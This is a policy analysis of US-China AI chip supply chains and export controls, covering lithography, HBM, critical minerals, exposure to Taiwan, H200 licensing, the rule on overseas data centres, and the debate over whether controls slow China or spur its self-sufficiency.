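How soon a supply cut-off would hurt depends on the input. A lithography machine can print wafers for many years, so a ban on new ones would mainly stop SMIC from expanding, as long as it could still get parts and repairs. Factories need a constant supply of HBM, which goes into the finished chip, and photoresist, which is used up on every wafer. China imports nearly all its photoresist for immersion machines, so an embargo on that chemical could reduce Chinese chip production sooner than an embargo on machines.

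### Enough chips to keep up

China's leading AI companies still rely on American chips to compete. The Institute for Progress estimates that chips rented abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Together they make up about 45%, not counting the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimates that the Chinese-designed chips in China are equivalent to about 1 million Nvidia H100s, compared with the equivalent of more than 30 million in the United States.

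Chinese manufacturers can't respond quickly to the shortage. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become packaged Ascend chips, compared with around three months for similar processes at TSMC. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe industry-wide capacity shortage from 2027 until at least mid-2028. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years.

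Huawei seems willing to accept weaker chips in return for a reliable supply. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that "even if the technology is a bit less advanced, at least we have something", Mint reports.

China could probably catch up sooner by continuing to buy foreign chipmaking machines than by insisting on its own, but it would remain more dependent on foreign suppliers. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft argues in The Lithography Lever that if China keeps importing immersion lithography machines at the recent rate, it could approach or even match American AI chipmaking within a decade. It would then have enough chips but still depend on ASML's machines to make them.

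### What the United States buys from abroad

American companies supply nearly all the AI chips that the United States uses, and those chips are the best available, but few are made in the United States. Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. Even chips from American factories have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have no manufacturer outside Taiwan that could make advanced chips on the scale they need.

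TSMC's limited wafer supply already affects American companies in peacetime. CNAS (2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that this supply, rather than electricity, is the bottleneck for AI. Wei has an interest in saying so, but an executive at Broadcom, a TSMC customer, said much the same.

Memory and lithography are just as concentrated. Most HBM comes from South Korea, although the United States has a large domestic supplier in Micron. New factories in Arizona need EUV machines from the Dutch company ASML as much as those in Taiwan do. South Korea and the Netherlands have little reason to cut off American customers. The bigger danger is a war, a blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan, which lies on a fault line about 160 kilometres from China.

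The United States is trying to bring more chip production home. Jacobs writes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that TSMC has committed more than $50 billion to three plants in Arizona and has agreed to add four more by 2028. Samsung is investing about $45 billion in two factories in Texas, and Intel is expanding in Arizona and may build a $100 billion campus in Ohio. Nvidia and Apple have agreed to buy chips from TSMC's Arizona plants.

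The projects under way should raise American capacity by roughly 50% by 2030, but the country would still produce only about 10% of the world's chips. That figure covers all chips, so it doesn't show how many advanced AI chips the new plants will make. Industry executives say American-made chips cost over 25% more, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The American plants can be a generation behind because Taiwan insists that TSMC introduce its newest processes on the island first.

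Full independence isn't a realistic aim for the United States either, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026). The think tank recommends approving second suppliers in advance, building mineral reserves and investing in selected factories.

### Minerals from China

China's strongest position is in raw materials. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. It is also the largest producer of germanium. It has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in the magnets and lasers of chipmaking machines.

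China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for American chip controls. In 2025, during a wider trade war, its controls on rare earths helped persuade Washington to back down. Beijing suspended the mineral ban in November 2025 as part of a truce, and on 24 November 2026 extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Its pause on further rare-earth controls ends on 10 January.

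Despite the truce, rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the dispute escalated, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*. The tariff truce expires on 10 January, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and Miller notes in *The chip war’s next battleground* that the two presidents did not extend it further at their November summit in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if Washington enforces its new limits on overseas data centres.

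American chipmakers buy just over 5% of their equipment and materials directly from China, according to Ruberry. But a factory may have to stop if it lacks one essential material, even one it normally spends little on. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) adds that many electronic products from other countries contain Chinese circuit boards. Beijing would find it hard to cut off only the boards that end up with American users.

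China's hold on minerals will probably weaken sooner than the West's hold on lithography. Governments can stockpile gallium and pay for refineries elsewhere, and both are easier than building an EUV machine. Until they do, Beijing can retaliate quickly when Washington tightens its chip controls.

### What would happen if Taiwan's chips stopped?

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. It modelled the loss of Taiwanese chips and a separation of the two countries' supply chains, using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

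Input-output tables can reveal chips that a company buys without knowing it. Suppose a carmaker spends 2% of its revenue on chips and 10% on electronic parts, and that the makers of those parts spend 20% of their own revenue on chips:

2% + 10% × 20% = 4%

The carmaker depends on twice as many chips as its own purchases suggest. A full model repeats this step for the suppliers' suppliers, and so on. If a matrix *A* lists what each industry buys from the others per dollar of its output, the total is:

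*A* + *A*<sup>2</sup> + *A*<sup>3</sup> + … = (*I* − *A*)<sup>−1</sup> − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Researchers can then remove one country's chips and calculate how much production depended on them. With data of this kind, Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, found that American reliance on Chinese suppliers was much larger than ordinary trade figures suggest. The OECD study *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* used newer tables that separate chips from other electronics, which makes it possible to trace them into products such as cars.

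China's greater exposure is plausible because Chinese factories make so much of the world's electronics. They put imported chips into phones, computers and cars, many of them for export, and would have to stop work without those chips. The American economy relies more on services, which use fewer chips for each dollar of output.

Two other studies also estimate that China would lose more than the United States, but by a smaller margin. A confidential 2022 analysis for the American chip industry's trade association estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 16% in China and 11% in the United States, a ratio of about 1.5. Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled a war between the two countries over Taiwan and put first-year losses at 11% of GDP for China and 6.6% for the United States, a ratio of 1.7. A war would also disrupt shipping and finance, so its estimates aren't directly comparable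 with Epoch AI's. Together, the three studies are good evidence that China's economy is more exposed, but weaker evidence that the ratio is as high as 2.7.

The comparison looks quite different for AI alone. Input-output tables count spending on chips of every kind, from car controllers to Nvidia's Rubin, and most of those chips aren't used for AI. Taiwan makes the dies for nearly all of America's new AI compute, while China's SMIC now makes most of Huawei's AI dies. If Taiwanese production stopped, the United States would lose most of its supply of new AI chips, and China would lose mainly the Nvidia chips it smuggles in, buys legally or rents abroad.

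RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that dependence on Taiwan could give China an advantage, and that the United States would have few good ways to respond if China took control of the island. In their latest public assessment, however, American intelligence agencies judge that China's leaders don't currently plan to invade in 2027.

American companies would still have the chips they had already installed, which provide many times as much compute as Huawei adds in a year. Huawei might be unable to maintain its current output, because the United States and its allies would probably stop supplying SMIC with spare parts and photoresist during a war.

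## Do US export controls slow China down or speed up its independence?

US export controls do both. They have kept Chinese companies short of computing power and pushed them towards domestic suppliers they used to avoid. Until about 2030, China probably loses far more computing power than its extra effort to make its own chips can replace. After that, the balance is much less certain. By late 2026, Beijing was also turning away most of the Nvidia chips that Washington had approved.

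### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia makes for China, but it relented in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the US government 15% of the company's revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Beijing responded by restricting imports of the H20.

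On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to McGuire. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. BIS had previously refused such sales by default. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip falls below limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP), which is speed times bit length. The TPP limit is 21,000, and the H200 scores about 16,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above the limit.

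The seller must show that the sale won't delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers need. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of each shipment. Sales of a product to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, so the US government can also collect a 25% tariff on them.

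BIS kept its presumption of denial for licences to supply Chinese companies' sites abroad, so Alibaba had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries need a licence wherever they are, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). This had been unclear since May 2025, when BIS said it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration.

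Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters, as cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

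### The Megaspeed inquiry

Nvidia's announcement came during a scandal that also changed the politics of export controls. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang, an executive at the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, was passing information to Beijing. It also reported that the officials knew of her connection to Jensen Huang, who is not related to her (Observer, 2026). China's foreign ministry denies the espionage allegation. The Commerce Department has investigated whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, smuggled chips to China. Nvidia says it looked into earlier claims of diversion and found no evidence.

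Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. He told House members that he didn't believe Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset and hadn't known of concerns about her company's compliance, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

The affair weakened Nvidia, the industry's most effective lobbyist. In 2025 the company had led a campaign that removed the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to put three tougher measures in that year's defence bill. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections also helped, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

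Enforcement may become stricter too. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he doesn't appear on 17 December. Nvidia has set up a board committee on export compliance and will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its processors are.

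### The rule on overseas data centres

Days after Huang's resignation, the administration restricted renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect on the 19th. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, which suggests that the Commerce Department did not lead it. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than its content, since lawyers had expected parts of it.

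A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

Tencent's contract for 15,000 B200s in Japan is almost 50 times that size. The rule also covers chips already in place. Operators that serve such customers have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, so ByteDance may be able to keep some foreign chips for TikTok.

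Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, though American companies that report them are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for foreign foundries to treat advanced chips as unrestricted when the designer is not on an approved list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That could help prevent a repeat of Huawei's purchase of 2.9 million TSMC dies through a shell company.

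The rule has two weak points. The threshold applies to one data centre, or to several that share work, so a Chinese company might rent small groups of chips at unconnected sites. These would be of little use for training but could be enough for inference. The government's legal authority is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it that authority (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The House passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 (Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, 2026), but it hasn't become law.

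### Three bills in the defence package

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three other bills the last approval they needed to join the defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. The administration already refuses to sell Blackwells, so the bill would mainly stop a president from offering them in a trade deal. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some means of tracking their location or inventory.

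The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking machines, would give Washington 150 days, extendable by 90, to persuade allies to adopt restrictions like its own. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign-made equipment, including immersion DUV machines. Those restrictions could begin between May and late August 2027 if the bill becomes law this month. An earlier version set a policy of refusing licences to service machines at designated Chinese plants (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The latest text still requires licences but would let officials grant them.

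| Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sale of Blackwell and Rubin chips to China | Barred by Washington |
| Sale of H200s to China | Possible with a US licence, but Beijing limits imports and Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Renting more than 750 H100s' worth of compute to a Chinese company | Licence needed since 19 November |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | In the defence package, not yet law |
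| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only |

### What each side argues

The case for tighter controls is based on America's larger supply of compute. McGuire argues that compute is the one advantage worth protecting because China equals or surpasses the United States in every other input to AI. In this view, Huawei is falling further behind because controls on chipmaking machines hold back its factories. The Institute for Progress reached a similar conclusion by looking at the models themselves. It estimated that extra compute would give the United States a 13-month lead if Chinese companies didn't use distillation.

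Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, but that this will take many years and selling it chips gives it "a big boost during that time" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls, as Huang has in relaxing them.

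Huang argues that protection from American competition strengthens Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips and software. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, describes the same cycle with approval, noting that SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter and that it spent $258 million on research. The argument is especially persuasive for software, because developers who have to use Huawei's CANN help improve it.

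Some supporters of sales also see dependence as a source of power, because Washington can threaten to cut off Chinese developers if they build everything on American chips. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compares Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, made a milder case for H200 sales, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

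Others care more about restricting chipmaking machines than chips, because a lithography machine can print wafers for many years, while a shipment of chips adds to China's compute only once. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on such equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead.

### Was China already trying before 2022?

China's government wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls of 2022, so the controls did not create its drive for self-sufficiency. The lithography company SMEE was founded in 2002, and *Made in China 2025* made chips a national goal in 2015.

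Before the controls, years of official support had persuaded few Chinese companies to buy Chinese equipment. Local suppliers' share of China's market for chipmaking tools rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to estimates from the broker Bernstein in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). The controls gave chipmakers their own reason to buy local tools, because a foreign supplier might have to stop deliveries at any time.

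It is harder to say how much of the increase the controls caused, because Chinese tools also improved, the AI boom raised demand for chips, and the state spent more. The US had also been restricting Huawei since 2019, so 2021 isn't a clean starting point for comparison.

The controls also prompted Chinese companies to stock up on foreign machines, an effect that neither side emphasises. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. In the short run, then, the controls increased purchases of foreign machines as well as Chinese ones.

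### Did access to Nvidia's chips reduce the effort?

Access to Nvidia chips probably reduced customers' interest in Chinese chips, but not the government's interest in making them. Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, McGuire says, while the state was already paying for alternatives. Chinese developers still generally prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them.

Washington's approval of H200 sales partly tested whether selling chips to China could restore its dependence on US technology. Beijing kept most of the H200s out, even though Chinese companies were desperate for compute. McGuire had predicted otherwise in December 2025, arguing that Beijing's refusal of the much weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to win permission for better chips. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwells, but protecting Huawei is now the simpler explanation.

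Beijing can undermine efforts to keep China dependent on US chips by limiting how many it accepts. It can let in enough to ease shortages at its most important developers and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. Washington also made dependence look risky when it cut off sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and then allowed them again three months later. That gave Chinese buyers good reason to keep a second supplier.

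The test can't show what would have happened without any controls. Beijing made its choice after years of American restrictions, and it might have been more relaxed about Nvidia without them.

Huang's argument about protected demand also has a weakness. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so more Nvidia chips in China wouldn't necessarily reduce the number Huawei sells. They would be more likely to lower its prices and profits. Protection gives Huawei more money and more committed users, but neither quickly fixes its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

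### How much compute would sales add?

McGuire estimated that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Newer forecasts support this. The cautious forecast for all Chinese companies in 2028 is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and an optimistic one is about 4 million.

If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split 3 million chips equally, each would get 750,000. Each company's share would provide more than nine times the compute at Huawei's Horinger site and about two-thirds of the compute at Colossus 2. McGuire also warns that Chinese cloud companies could use the extra chips to compete with American cloud companies abroad.

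However, the rule that BIS issued a month later would probably have prevented sales on that scale. It limited H200 shipments to China to half the number shipped to American customers, so Nvidia would have had to ship 6 million to American customers to send China 3 million. By McGuire's figures, Nvidia made about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, a fifth of them Hoppers, and about half as many AI chips in 2024. Even if every chip from 2024 and every Hopper from 2025 had been an H200 for an American customer, the total would be about 3.2 million, and the limit for China about 1.6 million. The limit could have risen much further only if American customers had bought large numbers of the ageing H200 in 2026.

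| Source of compute | H100e | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario | 3 million | 3.4 times |
| Rough maximum under the 50% limit | 1.6 million | 1.8 times |
| Chips rented abroad in 2026 | about 1 million | 1.1 times |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 0.7 times |
| Licensed sales, late July to late October 2026 | about 80,000 | 0.1 times |

The last row assumes that all $2.4 billion went on H200s at $30,000 each.

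The Institute for Progress's estimates give a rough idea of what these amounts mean for AI models. It puts China's total compute at 4.6 million H100e, and its figures imply that each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Adding 3 million would shorten the American lead by:

log<sub>2</sub>(7.6 ÷ 4.6) × 3.25 ≈ 2.4 months

The same calculation gives 1.4 months for 1.6 million chips and less than three weeks for the chips in Hong Kong. Losing all rented compute would set China back by about a month. These figures are based on the assumption that the leading developers get their usual share of any gain or loss in compute. The effect on those developers could be larger, because rented chips are newer than most and are in bigger clusters, and because a company could put its H200s into one large training site.

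By this measure, the rule on overseas data centres matters more than the H200 sales that took place. It should also matter more over time, since the Institute for Progress had expected rented compute to reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027.

### Are machines a better target than chips?

That depends on whether the aim is to limit China's output now or to stop it catching up later. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an immersion machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 80% of the year, and that each 7 nm-class wafer goes through such machines 60 times. If each wafer yields 20 finished Ascend 950s, one machine can support:

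200 × 8,760 × 80% ÷ 60 × 20 ≈ 470,000 chips a year

Huawei's entire output for 2026 would need only three or four lithography machines, and China has hundreds. A ban on new ones would do almost nothing to Huawei's current production, which depends mainly on memory. The December 2024 ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits that production more than any other control today, but it gets far less attention than Nvidia's or ASML's sales. Selling Nvidia's H200 to China partly undoes that ban, because the chip contains a type of HBM that American companies can't sell there separately.

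At the same yield and chip performance, China would need about 420 lithography machines just to print the logic dies to match Nvidia's expected 2028 output of roughly 100 million H100 equivalents. It would need many more for memory. Controls on these machines therefore matter most to China's position in the 2030s, when its output might otherwise approach America's.

The best argument against the MATCH Act is that it would affect much more than AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm-class chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and couldn't expand that production without new machines. Equipment makers would also lose sales that help pay for research. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share of Applied Materials' and Tokyo Electron's.

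Nvidia has a weaker case than ASML for needing Chinese sales. Licensed chips for China brought in only about 2% of its revenue in the quarter to October, yet its total revenue was twice that of a year earlier. The investment bank Jefferies thought the data-centre rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, but Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue because other customers are waiting for the chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). ASML can't count on other customers to replace lost Chinese sales, since Chinese chipmakers have been some of its largest customers.

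ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the act would speed up Chinese development of competing machines. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times, says that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, Shanghai Aishengna could hire ASML's local engineers, take the machines apart and study their data. The softer wording on servicing reduces that danger if Washington grants licences.

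Another problem is that the MATCH Act would give Chinese buyers five to eight months to stockpile machines. BIS cited the danger of stockpiling when it defended the lack of notice for its 2022 controls. How much Chinese buyers could buy depends on how quickly ASML can deliver and whether the Dutch government, which already licenses some of these machines, intervenes first. The Dutch foreign minister said in November that he was focused on making sure the act didn't pass.

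### Does the delay outlast the added effort?

One way to answer is to compare the AI chips China might have bought without controls with all the AI chips it makes. This comparison deliberately favors the view that controls backfire, because it counts every Chinese AI chip as a result of the controls, including those China would have made anyway.

| Compute added per year | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
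| A fifth of Nvidia's output | 4.6 million H100e | about 20 million H100e |
| A tenth of Nvidia's output | 2.3 million H100e | about 10 million H100e |
| Everything Chinese companies make | 0.9 to 1.6 million H100e | 1.5 to 4 million H100e |

China accounted for close to a fifth of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Buying a fifth of Nvidia's output today would cost about $90 billion a year, roughly two-thirds of what China spends on AI infrastructure, so a tenth may be more realistic. Even at a tenth, China loses more than it could possibly gain in both years, and the gap grows. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for 2030, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s. Chinese output could match a tenth of Nvidia's only at about that point, and Nvidia will probably have grown further by then.

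The calculation ignores the possibility that Beijing might have limited Nvidia's sales even without American controls. In that case, the controls affected China less than the table suggests. Chips bought before the cut-off also matter, because Chinese companies still use them.

The added effort could produce results in the 2030s. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese foundries to meet nearly three-quarters of the country's demand for advanced wafers by 2035, and in the most detailed forecast, Chinese lithography machines are making 7 nm chips at scale at about the same time. If the controls bring those dates forward by several years, Washington will lose some of its power to restrict China sooner, but nobody has a good estimate of how many years that might be.

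The choice therefore depends partly on when one expects AI to matter most. The compute that China lacks now deserves more weight if the decisive advances come before 2030. A contest lasting decades gives more reason to worry about the industry China is building, but also more reason to restrict the machines that industry still needs.

Whatever China would have done without export controls, its chip shortage is real and the controls are a large part of the cause. Chinese buyers face prices of about eight times the American level for smuggled servers, which they would have little reason to consider if Huawei could supply what they need. Given Beijing's treatment of the H200, Washington probably couldn't end China's drive for self-sufficiency now by selling it more chips.

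The chips in Hong Kong could provide better evidence about protected demand. If Beijing admits all 600,000 and Chinese companies still buy every Ascend Huawei can make, keeping Nvidia out has done little to increase Huawei's sales. If orders for Ascends fall, Huang's argument will look much stronger.
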